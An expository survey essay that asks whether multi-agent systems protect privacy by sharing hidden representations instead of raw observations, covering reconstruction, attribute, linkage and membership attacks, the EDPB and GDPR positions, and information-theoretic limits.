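# Does sharing hidden representations instead of raw observations protect privacy in multi-agent learning?

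## What agents share, and why it is said to protect privacy

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or software programs, learn or act in the same environment. Each agent runs a neural network on its own observations, and agents that cooperate usually also send each other messages. A message can contain the raw observation, such as a camera image, laser scan or text, or a hidden representation, which is an array of numbers that the network computes from the observation on the way to its output. Many recent systems send only the representation, usually to save bandwidth. Some designers also say that this protects privacy, because the raw observation never leaves the agent that collected it. Federated learning is similar in that participants train a shared model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own data.

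### Two robots in a building

*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) describes two ground robots searching a building. The scout has turned a corner, and its camera shows that the corridor ahead is blocked. The navigator is still behind the wall and about to take that corridor, and nothing in its own sensor data shows the blockage. In a variation not in the paper, the scout's image could also show a person near the obstacle and a letter with a name on it lying on a table. The navigator only needs to know which corridor to avoid, and the person may well not want the rest of the image shared.

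Researchers call the navigator's problem partial observability. Each agent observes only part of the environment's state, so no agent can choose its actions based on the full state. The usual remedy is to let the agents communicate.

In the simulated version of the task, the scout's image measures 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 12,288 numbers. An encoder E is a network that turns an observation o, such as this image, into a hidden representation z = E(o). The encoder that Wang, Zheng and Wu trained produces 64 numbers. They add two more for the scout's position relative to the navigator, so the message contains 66 numbers, compared with 12,290 for the image with the same two attached. The representation is called "hidden" only because its numbers arise inside the network, between its input and its output, not because they are concealed or encrypted.

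A decoder D turns a representation z back into an observation. An autoencoder is an encoder E and a decoder D trained together so that D(E(o)) is as close to o as possible. When z has far fewer numbers than o, the encoder cannot copy its input, so training pushes it to keep the information that most helps the decoder rebuild o.

Some encoders learn to predict the representation of one signal from the representation of another, instead of reconstructing pixels as an autoencoder does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who study such encoders in *Social-JEPA*, say that this training filters out detail peculiar to a single viewpoint. It is unclear whether that detail would include a face. The scout's encoder is also predictive, although its training included an auxiliary reconstruction task.

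The last basic concept is the world model, a network that summarises an agent's history in a hidden state and uses it to predict future observations or their representations. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Gao and Zhang, 2025) gives each simulated car a world model. At every time step, an encoder combines the new camera image with a running state carried over from earlier steps. A second network uses the result and the car's action to compute the next running state, from which the model can predict the next representation before the next image arrives. The cars share the current representation, the running state and a third vector for their planned route. If the scout worked this way, its message could depend on rooms it had already left, and withholding the current image would not show whether information about those rooms stayed private.

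### What agents can send

The table sets out four things that one agent can send another.

| What the agent sends | In the two-robot example | During training | During operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | The scout's camera image | Yes, if the agents pool their data | Yes |
| Hidden representation | The 64 numbers that the encoder computes from the image | In some systems | Yes |
| Short learned message | A symbol or a couple of numbers whose use the robots learned together | Yes | Yes |
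| Model parameters or updates | The encoder's weights, or changes to them | Yes | Seldom |

Research on road vehicles has the most settled vocabulary for these choices. In cooperative perception, cars and roadside units combine sensor information so that a car can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes three schemes. In early fusion, vehicles send raw data. In intermediate fusion, which the survey calls the mainstream, each vehicle runs its encoder and sends the resulting features, another name for a hidden representation. In late fusion, vehicles send finished results, such as a list of detected objects. These are outputs of the network, so the table leaves them out.

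Agents built on language models normally exchange text, but they can also exchange internal representations. *Beyond tokens* (2026) ranks these by how much information they carry. Embeddings, the vectors that represent the words themselves, carry the least because they contain none of the agent's intermediate computation. Hidden states from deeper layers carry more because they also reflect the surrounding context. The KV cache, which stores a transformer's key and value vectors for every token it has read, carries still more.

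Short learned messages, unlike hidden representations, are trained specifically for communication. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025), two agents steered a point along a star-shaped curve while each observed one coordinate fully and the other coarsely or not at all. Each agent's internal state had dozens of numbers and its message had two. The agents exchanged messages during training, where one term of the objective encouraged their messages for the same moment to be similar. They also exchanged messages in operation, where each agent acted on whichever messages, its own or its partner's, better explained its recent observations.

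Messages can contain even less information. In Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, agents exchange only names for objects, and a listener can then generate an image of the named object. The image comes from the listener's own model of, say, a kind of fruit, so generating it falls well short of recovering the speaker's particular view.

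A single system may send different things at different stages. Wang, Zheng and Wu first copy the same encoder weights to both robots, which then exchange only representations and positions. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broadly similar framework, which optimises one set of parameters for all the agents during training and has them broadcast latent states and actions during operation.

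The stage at which agents share information matters for privacy. *Sarus* (2026), a proposal for combining different vendors' perception systems under encryption, contrasts federated learning, which aggregates updates during training, with cooperative perception, which shares outputs that bear directly on specific scenes. The scout's messages are of the second kind, since each concerns one corridor at one moment. In the simulation, the scout sends ten of them a second.

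### The claim as an argument

Put as an argument, the privacy claim runs roughly as follows.

1. The raw observation never leaves the agent whose sensors delivered it.
2. What leaves is a hidden representation, which is smaller than the observation and which no person can read.
3. Therefore the observation stays private.

If agents send only hidden representations, their raw observations stay with them by design. But the person recorded in the corridor presumably cares less about where an observation is stored than about what others can learn from it.

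Hidden representations are smaller than the observations behind them in some systems and larger in others. The scout's vector has less than a hundredth as many numbers as its image. By contrast, *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration* (Yang, Ai and Zhang, 2025) describes a driving system whose encoder computes features from each camera image at four levels of resolution. Together, the four levels take up about 22.2 MB per frame before compression, nearly four times the 5.98 MB of the uncompressed image. The features are smaller than the image, at 5.48 MB, only when the car leaves out the finest level.

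A human reader could not look at 64 numbers and see a corridor, but the navigator has to extract something from them or the message would be useless. Before they fix the encoder, Wang, Zheng and Wu check that a simple linear classifier can recover the content a teammate would need. In the driving system of Wang, Gao and Zhang, a receiving car feeds the shared numbers into its own world model, and the accuracy of its predictions 30 steps ahead rises from 63 to 80 per cent.

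Withholding the encoder and decoder from an outsider may not be enough to keep shared representations private. Zhang and colleagues trained predictive encoders separately on different views of the same environment and found that a single matrix often translates one encoder's representations into the other's with good accuracy. For vectors of 384 numbers, the matrix takes up roughly 0.6 MB. Fitting it requires paired observations of the same scenes, which an outsider may or may not have.

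Even if both premises hold in full, the conclusion follows only if whoever holds a small, unreadable vector cannot work out from it what the observation contained. Writers seldom state this further premise, and it is false in general. An autoencoder's representation is small and meaningless to a person, yet engineers train it so that a decoder can rebuild the image.

At the other extreme, an encoder that reduced the scout's image to a single bit, set to 1 if the left corridor is blocked, would reveal almost nothing about the person or the letter. All encoders used in practice fall between these two extremes. Whether the missing premise is true therefore depends on which details the encoder keeps and what the recipient has to work with, and the three-line argument leaves out both.

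### Bandwidth and ease of use

Papers tend to give two other reasons for sharing representations alongside privacy, often in the same paragraph, and the three are worth considering separately.

Bandwidth is the more common reason for sharing hidden representations. Wang, Gao and Zhang give the size of the data a car shares per time step as 0.11 MB, compared with 5 MB for the raw input. According to *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (2026), bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers laid over a map of the car's surroundings, became the default for vehicles to share because of the need to balance performance against bandwidth.

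The other reason is that representations are easier for the receiver to use. The sender has already done the heavy computation, as Yang and colleagues point out for laser scans. The receiver may also learn faster from a compact vector than from pixels. When Wang, Zheng and Wu trained the navigator on the scout's representation, it picked the clear corridor in 99.7 per cent of episodes, compared with an average of 82 per cent when they used the raw image. However, the comparison rests on three training runs against five, and the difference is not statistically significant.

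These are good engineering reasons, and both are supported by measurements, but neither is evidence of privacy. A thumbnail photograph of a face is also small and easy to use, and it can still identify the person. Ease of use may even reduce privacy. The scout's message means the same thing to every teammate because they all carry the same encoder, so any teammate can run images of its choice through the encoder and compare the results with what the scout sent.

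### Who makes the claim

The idea predates the current interest in robots and world models. In 2018 Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar described the method now known as split learning. A data owner runs the first layers of a neural network on its own records and sends the resulting activations to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients that the owner needs to adjust its part. Praneeth Vepakomma, Gupta, Raskar and a colleague applied the method to medicine the same year, in a paper subtitled "Distributed deep learning without sharing raw patient data". The subtitle contains the first premise of the privacy argument, that the raw data is not shared. This appeals to hospitals because they often cannot hand over their scans at all.

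*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for Collaborative Data Sharing via Auto-encoder Latent Space Embeddings* (Quintero-Ossa, Solano and colleagues, 2022) proposes that organisations train autoencoders and share the resulting representations, so that several of them can contribute to one predictive model without exchanging the original records. It calls the output "privacy-preserving embedded data", explicitly treating the data as private because the original records are not shared. The participants are organisations with datasets rather than agents with observations, but the same reasoning applies to both. Autoencoders are a slightly awkward choice for this purpose because they are trained with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the representation, so privacy must depend largely on who holds the decoder or could train another.

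For vehicles, Yang and colleagues state the privacy argument most clearly when they explain why their cars transmit features: "A key motivation is privacy". They write that raw images and laser scans may expose faces, licence plates and the layout of a scene, whereas features "abstract these low-level details" and keep what perception requires. This is a rationale for the design, and their experiments measure how well the cars detect and track objects. In *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that privacy concerns discourage the parties involved from sharing raw sensor data, which suggests that the worry is real in the industry. They look for ways to share raw data with less leakage, so sharing features is not the only possible response.

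*General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a survey of cooperating vehicles, drones and robots, makes the weaker claim that sharing features lowers privacy risk. It places feature sharing between sharing raw data, which it says carries prohibitive privacy risks, and sharing final decisions, which it ranks as the most confidential option. It says that sending features helps by "reducing the surface area for privacy leakage", but that the features remain open to reconstruction attacks and need explicit protection. This position is much easier to defend than the three-line argument, but the survey doesn't state how much the risk falls, so that still has to be established.

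Other recent papers reject this inference. *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* warns that someone could recover vehicles' type and colour from shared features and use these details to track them. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026), which deals with home robots, starts from the premise that privacy risk remains even when camera images stay local, because what the robot derives from them can still be sensitive. For language-model agents, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) lists among its limitations that "a latent channel is not a privacy mechanism", since the states may encode sensitive information even if people cannot read them.

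Not every paper that avoids sharing raw observations claims that doing so protects privacy. *Latent Telepathy* argues from bandwidth and usefulness and never mentions privacy as a benefit. Wang, Gao and Zhang introduce their shared representations to address communication overhead and poor scaling. Nomura and colleagues do bar each agent from direct access to the other's internal state, but their subject is decentralised learning. Their phrase "private observation space" is a technical term for the set of observations that an agent can receive. Zhang and colleagues refer to settings in which models "cannot share raw data or parameters" without tying this to privacy, and the restriction could have many other causes, such as cost.

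A paper that explicitly promises privacy may be referring to something other than the observations. *Faster-HEAL* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) describes a method for cars from different manufacturers, whose encoders produce incompatible features. Earlier methods retrained the network of a car joining the group, while *Faster-HEAL* leaves that network unchanged and trains a small adapter on the receiving side. The paper says this design "preserves the privacy of participating agents by requiring only their intermediate features". It then explains that the joining car keeps its sensor configuration and model parameters private, which manufacturers regard as proprietary, although each car still announces a type code for its sensor and encoder. The design protects a company's trade secrets but does not affect whether someone could recover a passer-by's face from the features.

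## What "private" can mean, and private from whom

Privacy can mean protecting a carmaker's secret parameters or a passer-by's face. Even for the face alone, "private" can refer to several guarantees, five of which recur in research and law.

1. No reconstruction: nobody can recover the observation from its hidden representation, exactly or closely enough to matter. Researchers call such a recovery inversion.
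2. No attribute inference: nobody can learn a chosen fact from the representation, such as who is in the picture or how old they are, even without recovering the picture.
3. No linkage: nobody can tell that two messages concern the same person, vehicle or place.
4. No membership inference: nobody can tell whether a particular item, such as one person's record, was in the data behind a message or a model.
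5. Appropriate flow: information reaches only the people, and serves only the purposes, that fit the setting it came from.

Papers on shared representations mostly test the promise of no reconstruction. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, study language-model agents that send each other KV caches, and they call a shared cache unsafe if a trained decoder can recover an agent's sensitive input from it. They compare the attacker's success with what it could have guessed anyway. If s is the sensitive input and M the set of messages the attacker sees, the leakage is roughly

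E[−log p(s)] − E[−log p(s | M)].

The first term measures how uncertain a capable attacker is about s without any messages, and the second measures how uncertain the same attacker is after reading them. If the two are equal, the messages did not help the attacker. A high success rate alone is weak evidence that the messages leak s, since anyone who guesses that a family is home at three in the morning will usually be right. Even when the two terms are equal, a cache could still reveal that two requests came from the same user.

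The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, contain three tests for anonymous data. The data must not contain a combination of values unique to one individual, let anyone match its records to other records of the same people, or let anyone draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that passes all three can count as anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. Most of the research instead measures whether the original data can be reconstructed, and none of the three tests is about reconstruction itself.

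### Where the promises come apart

Researchers often score an attacker's reconstruction of an image by its mean squared error, the squared difference between original and reconstruction averaged over all pixels. This score can miss a small identifying detail. Suppose an attacker reconstructs a street scene from a car's shared features, and the result is too blurred for anyone to recognise the street, but one number plate is legible. A plate 100 pixels wide and 20 high covers 2,000 pixels, or 0.2 per cent of a one-megapixel image, so it hardly affects the average. The attack would score as a failure even though the plate identifies its vehicle. A reconstruction that was sharp everywhere except at the plate would score very well.

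The EDPB has a better test for such cases. A result is accurate enough if it is close and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person from others and treat them differently. An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset.

A message can reveal private information even if nobody can reconstruct an image from it. Suppose a home robot tells the other devices in the house which of its four residents are home, using one bit for each. The message has 16 possible values, so no decoder could rebuild an image of the living room from it. But it reveals exactly who is home, and a few weeks of such messages would show a burglar when the house is usually empty.

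A sequence of messages can reveal more than any single message in it. One of the EDPB's examples is a set of 24-hour location tracks from a mobile app, without names or other direct identifiers. One user is in the same residential building every weekday night and in the same commercial building from nine to five, so anyone who sees the track can infer where that person lives and works.

A designer may instead want the data to be recoverable and only one fact about it hidden. Huang and Poupart (2023), in *Defensive Collaborative Learning*, imagine a bank that shares customer data with an online retailer. The bank wants the data to be useful, but it doesn't want the retailer to learn how it predicts which customers will default, because the retailer might start offering credit itself. They call this "objective privacy". Their encoder should let a decoder rebuild the data as accurately as possible,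 while ensuring that even the best predictor the partner could train with what it receives and its own data makes at least a set amount of error on the protected function.

They tested the idea on 48,842 census records, splitting the columns between two participants and using a small neural network as the protected function. Without any sharing, an attacker's predictions explained 37 per cent of the variation in the function's output. When the participants shared ordinary autoencoder representations, the figure rose to 95 per cent. Two protective methods reduced it to 80 and 63 per cent, but made reconstruction errors about five and thirteen times larger. This partial protection was for the bank. A customer who didn't want the retailer to see their record would gain little from a method designed to keep the record recoverable.

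Linkage is possible without decoding anything. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a list of the pages a visitor has read and a pseudonym computed from technical details of the visitor's device. The company receives no name, email or IP address. But the same device keeps producing the same pseudonym, so the company can follow the visitor from site to site and choose adverts accordingly, and the EDPB treats the visitor as identifiable.

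A hidden representation can serve as a pseudonym in the same way. An encoder without added randomness always maps the same input to the same vector, and usually maps similar inputs to similar vectors, so someone who cannot decode any of the messages may still notice that the same van passes every morning.

Details that are harmless on their own can also single out a person when combined. The EDPB describes a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The same reasoning underlies the warning that others could track cars by the type and colour recovered from shared features.

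Membership is easy to overlook because a record's presence alone may reveal the private fact. If a supposedly anonymous dataset comes from the members of a rowing club, anyone who can work out that Alex's data was in it learns that Alex belongs to the club. The test can be very simple for a single message. Suppose an agent sends a representation of a letter it has read, and the recipient has the same encoder and a copy of the letter it suspects the agent read. The recipient encodes its copy and compares the two representations. A match strongly suggests that the agent read that letter, and the recipient doesn't need to reconstruct anything to find this out.

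An unwelcome inference about someone can be made without breaking the membership promise. For example, a bank's old loan records may show that people with certain characteristics tend to default, and the bank may then refuse a new applicant who was never in those records. The EDPB does not treat this as a privacy failure in the records. It suggests producing the data twice, with and without one person's record, and checking whether the inference about that person works equally well both times. If it does, the inference doesn't depend on their record. Differential privacy turns a similar comparison into a mathematical guarantee. But even a perfect guarantee about membership leaves attribute inference possible, including the kind that led the bank to refuse the applicant.

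Appropriate flow is the least mathematical of the five promises. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea in 2004 as contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. One describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, sending a patient's diagnosis to a specialist follows the norms, but sending it to an employer breaches them.

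If the building the two robots are searching is on fire, the person in the corridor presumably wants the scout to send the clearest image it can, so the message is meant to allow full reconstruction. A landlord who kept that image to check for unauthorised tenants would still breach the promise. The EDPB gives a more ordinary example, in which a firm collects location data from taxis to improve their routes, but the data also shows when each driver takes a break. An encoder can help by discarding whatever the task doesn't need, but it cannot by itself ensure that the promise is kept, because that depends on what recipients do with the data afterwards.

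### Who might read a message, and with what

Secure messaging normally protects a message from everyone except its recipient. When agents share representations, the recipient may also be an adversary. Encrypting the radio link would stop outsiders from reading the scout's messages, but not the navigator, which carries the scout's encoder and must decrypt the messages to use them. The standard assumption is that a teammate is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it receives.

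What an adversary can learn depends heavily on what it already holds, and four resources matter most:

- The encoder's weights. Whoever has these can calculate how any change to an image would change its representation, and can search for an image that produces the one received.
- The right to query the encoder. Submitting images and collecting their representations yields matched pairs, from which an attacker can train a decoder without ever seeing the weights.
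- Similar data. Someone who has seen thousands of office corridors can fill in much of a corridor that the message only hints at.
- A long record of messages. Routines and repeated encounters show up in the record even when no single message reveals much.

A teammate with the shared encoder and its own camera has the first three from the start. An eavesdropper starts with less but can catch up. It could park beside a junction, film the traffic and record the messages that passing cars broadcast, collecting roughly matched pairs of footage and messages without anyone's permission. Asif and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the agents' model family, and suggest it might obtain the shared caches through a compromised agent or logs.

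A server that relays or combines messages may be better placed than either. It receives what every agent sends and can store all of it, and the company that runs it may have trained the encoder. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone from data also includes rogue employees, the police, foreign intelligence agencies, criminals, and the person's neighbours and friends. A neighbour may never see a message but may know who drives the van. The EDPB cautions against dismissing any of them for lack of motive, since motives are hard to establish and can change.

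Agents can also pool what they receive. Asif and colleagues distinguish leakage through a single link from leakage through all the messages in a system, and point out that information that is hard to recover from any one message may be much easier to recover from all of them together.

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of The Cost of Decentralization for Learning and Inference*, build an adversary's prior knowledge into the definition of privacy. Each of K agents observes one feature X_k, and a third party, such as a server, combines the features into a shared output X̂ that all of them receive. The scheme is ε-private if, for every agent k,

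I(X̂; X_k | X^(−k)) ≤ ε.

Here X^(−k) stands for all the features except agent k's. The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much more the shared output reveals about agent k's feature to an observer who already knows all the others. Jose and Simeone call this observer a strong eavesdropper and note that the measure also applies to curious agents.

A two-bit example shows how the privacy of a message can depend on what its recipient already knows. Let X₁ be 1 if there is a person in the scout's room and 0 otherwise, and let X₂ be the same for the navigator's room. The two bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The server broadcasts only X̂, which is whether the bits differ. An outsider learns nothing about either room, because I(X̂; X₁) = 0. The navigator knows its own bit and can work out the scout's exactly, so I(X̂; X₁ | X₂) is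 one bit, the maximum possible.

Jose and Simeone's definition catches this leak but can miss others. If both robots watch the same room, X₁ always equals X₂, and the left-hand side is zero even if the server broadcasts the scout's bit openly. The strong eavesdropper learns nothing because it already knew the bit, but an outsider who knew neither bit learns whether anyone is in the room. Testing only against the adversary with more knowledge can therefore miss a leak to one with less.

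The table sets the five promises against four adversaries and gives, for each pair, what puts the promise at risk.

| Promise | Teammate | Server | Eavesdropper | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reconstruction | Often has the encoder and can train a decoder on its own observations | Sees every agent's messages and may have the encoder | Must first obtain the encoder, query access or matched pairs | Can combine several views of one scene |
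| No attribute inference | Must be able to read some facts to do its job, and can try for others | Can train one classifier on messages from the whole group | Needs some messages whose content it knows | Can label one another's messages |
| No linkage | Meets the same people and places repeatedly | Has the longest record | Needs only to compare messages, without decoding them | Can follow someone from one agent's area into the next |
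| No membership inference | Can encode a suspected item and compare | Can do the same across a whole archive | Can do the same once it has a copy of the encoder | Can pool their lists of suspected items |
| Appropriate flow | May keep a message or use it for another purpose | May store, sell or hand over its records | Was never a proper recipient | May pass messages outside the group |

### Whether an undecodable representation is personal data

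The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A recent judgment, in a case unrelated to neural networks, helps to clarify whether this includes a vector of numbers that its holder cannot decode.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone from it (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025, the press release on *EDPS v SRB*). The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The SRB passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that linking a comment to its author required further information. Some of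 the people affected complained that nobody had told them. The Court held that the SRB's duty to inform people about recipients depended on whether the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could do later. The data would be non-personal for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not lift the pseudonymisation, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes.

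By analogy, whether a hidden representation is personal data would depend on who holds it. The scout's operator has the original image, so the representation is personal data for that operator, which would have to tell people which parties receive it. A teammate with the same encoder could train a decoder, so it would find it hard to argue that it cannot identify anyone. An independent recipient without the encoder could make that argument more convincingly.

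The EDPB's draft narrows that case considerably. A recipient that could easily hire someone to identify people counts as able to identify them, and a contract forbidding identification does not have the force of a legal ban. If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data becomes personal for the recipient too. A cloud company that processes messages on a robot operator's behalf must treat them as personal data whenever they are personal data for the operator, even if the company cannot decode them.

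The law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added an amendment on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier draft, reported in September, would have stated outright that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The European Parliament had not agreed its own position when the governments announced theirs, and negotiations between the two could not start until it did.

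## How much an encoder hides: the mathematics

A careful defender of the three-line argument for privacy can replace it with three stronger claims.

1. An encoder discards information about the observation.
2. What it discards is what is private.
3. No receiver can restore what the encoder discarded.

If all three are true, sharing the representation is safe no matter how clever the receiver is. Samuelson (2026), an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, makes about the strongest version of this case in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*. Samuelson proposes training an encoder for one prediction task and letting only its short output vectors leave a trusted site, and calls these vectors "structurally non-invertible". In one test, the encoder reduces each 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit to two numbers. A simple classifier identifies 98.61 per cent of the digits from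 those numbers and 92.42 per cent from the pixels.

### What processing does to information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(X) of an observation X is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out what X is. The mutual information between X and its representation Z is the part of that uncertainty that seeing Z removes:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

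Suppose one of eight corridors is blocked, each equally likely, and a message narrows the possibilities to two. The uncertainty falls from three bits to one, so the message carries two bits of information about which corridor is blocked.

The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when someone processes a signal further. If W depends on X only through Z, then

I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Z).

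No computation on Z, with or without added randomness, can increase the information it carries about X. Now let A be a private fact, such as the name on the letter in the scout's image, and let Â be a receiver's guess at that fact from the representation alone. Applying the inequality twice gives

I(A; Â) ≤ I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

The right-hand step means the representation cannot carry more information about the name than the image does. The left-hand step means no decoder can extract more information about the name than the representation carries. If the scout's encoder has erased the name, the receiver cannot recover it from the 64 numbers, however much computation it uses.

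The inequality gives much weaker support to the claim that an encoder discards information, because "≤" allows the two sides to be equal. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) apply it layer by layer, so that information about the input can only fall or stay the same as it passes through a network. In many networks it stays the same. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers networks without randomness whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh and the sigmoid. In these networks, the mutual information between the input and any layer equals H(X), the input's full entropy, when the input is discrete, and is infinite when the input is continuous. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that almost all such networks lose no information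 about the input at any layer. Language models have a similar property.

For a network without noise, mutual information is a poor guide to what an attacker could recover. Suppose an observation consists of two real numbers and the encoder releases the first one exactly. The mutual information is infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits, yet the other number may remain completely hidden. Similarly, an encoder that multiplies a pixel's value by a millionth loses no information in theory, but a little rounding would erase the pixel in practice.

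Counting bits doesn't show how much an encoder hides either. Samuelson's two numbers take up 64 bits, compared with 6,272 for the image, so many of the possible 784-pixel arrays must share a code, and nobody can invert the encoder for all of them. But nearly all those arrays look like static, and an attacker only has to tell apart the digits that people actually write. The standard collection contains 70,000 of them, and 17 bits would be enough to give each its own code.

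The inequality covers only guesses made from Z alone, but a receiving teammate also has its own camera. If V is what the receiver already knows, the most it can learn about A from the message is I(A; Z | V), which may be larger than I(A; Z), as it was for the navigator in the two-room example. Jose and Simeone limit a conditional quantity of this kind. In their simulation with three agents, tightening that limit left the agents little better off than if they had decided alone.

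General knowledge of what corridors look like helps a receiver by reducing H(X), the uncertainty that the message has to remove. It does not add to the information the message carries about this particular corridor.

### Whether the discarded part is the private part

The data processing inequality doesn't distinguish private information from other information, so it doesn't show that an encoder discards what is private. What the encoder discards depends on training, which rewards it for keeping what its task needs but ordinarily doesn't penalise it for keeping other information. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), a network trained only to classify faces as male or female also learned to recognise people's race and identity, including races that did not appear in its training data.

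In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) examine whether better training could produce an encoder that keeps only what the task needs. Let Y be the answer to the task, which the recipient is supposed to learn, and let Z be the representation. They compare an attacker who sees only Y with one who sees both Y and Z. The leakage about a fact is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second attacker's chance of guessing it to the first's. They prove that if this leakage is at most γ bits for every possible fact, then Z cannot improve anyone's guess at Y by more than γ bits.

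For example, suppose that always giving the most common answer to a task is right half the time, and that using a representation raises the success rate to 90 per cent. The improvement is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. There must then be some other fact that the representation makes at least about 1.8 times as likely to be guessed correctly, even by someone who already knows the answer to the task.

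The theorem guarantees only that some fact leaks, and that fact could be one nobody minds revealing. It also assumes that the correct answer is always somewhat uncertain given the input, as it may be when people label faces as smiling or not. If the input fixes the answer exactly, an encoder can send only the answer. Even then, the answer itself may reveal private facts, which Stadler and colleagues call fundamental leakage.

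A different problem arises when the fact a designer wants to hide is related to the task. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves that if the correct answers are distributed differently among people with and without some attribute, no encoder can allow perfect predictions and also hide the attribute completely. The larger the difference, the more accuracy the designer must give up to hide the attribute. For instance, a home robot could not accurately predict who will need help on the stairs while concealing who is old.

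### Why useful encodings remain distinguishable

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask whether any encoder, random or not, can hide its inputs as thoroughly as encryption does. In their setting, the owner of a set of labeled training examples runs an encoding function on the set and publishes the result, and anyone can then train an ordinary model on it. They call the scheme an instance encoding if it processes the inputs separately from the labels. It may blend several inputs into each encoding, or encode each one alone as the scout does.

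Their test of privacy is a game borrowed from cryptography. The attacker chooses two inputs that have the same label. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encodes it and gives the encoding to the attacker, who must identify the input. The encoder passes if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. An encoder without randomness fails if the attacker can run it, as in the earlier example of the letter.

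Randomised encoders are harder to beat, but Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker can still beat them when their encodings are useful enough. Suppose the scout's representations support many unrelated yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the left corridor is blocked, whether a door is open and whether the lights are on. The attacker trains a model for each task on encoded data, then uses the models to predict the answers for the mystery encoding. It also knows the true answers for both candidate images, since it can look at them. Two images picked at random will differ on about half the questions, so even with some mistakes, the predictions will usually match one candidate much better than the other. The attacker wins more reliably when the encoding supports more tasks and supports them more accurately.

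A separate theorem covers schemes that process a whole dataset together. The attacker must tell apart two datasets of n examples that differ in only one. If the scheme supports even 51 per cent accuracy, some attacker can beat a coin toss by roughly 1/(3n). This rules out cryptographic secrecy, which requires the attacker's advantage to be negligible. But with 1,000 examples the advantage is only about 0.03 percentage points, and few people whose records were in the data would worry about that.

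The conflict has one exception. If there is only a single task, the encoder can replace each input with its correct label. The attacker's two candidates have the same label, so their encodings are identical and the attacker can't tell them apart, but the encodings are still perfectly useful for the task. Carlini and colleagues show more generally that if an encoding for a single task is both useful and hard to distinguish, someone can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from it, so the owner must in effect have solved the task before encoding anything.

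For the scout, this exception is the one-bit message that the left corridor is blocked. It works for a navigator that needs only that fact, but not for a team that wants one representation to serve many purposes, including unforeseen ones. This flexibility is a large part of the appeal of sharing representations.

The result does not show whether an attacker can recover an image it has never seen, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. In the game, the attacker already has both candidates and only has to choose between them. But distinguishing can be a step towards recovery. Carlini and colleagues also attacked InstaHide, a scheme that blends several images together and randomly flips the signs of the pixels. They trained a network to recognise which of 5,000 encodings shared an original image, then combined the encodings in each group to recover nearly identical copies of all 100 private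 images.

### A minimum error for every attacker

Instead of asking for indistinguishability, a designer can settle for a guarantee that every reconstruction will contain some minimum error. The usual measure is again the mean squared error, here for an observation of d numbers. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, connect this error to the entropy that remains after the attacker has seen the representation. They prove that no attacker's average error can be lower than

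(1/(2πe)) · exp(2H(X | Z)/d),

with the entropy measured in natural logarithms. Unfortunately, it is very hard to calculate this entropy for images and a real network.

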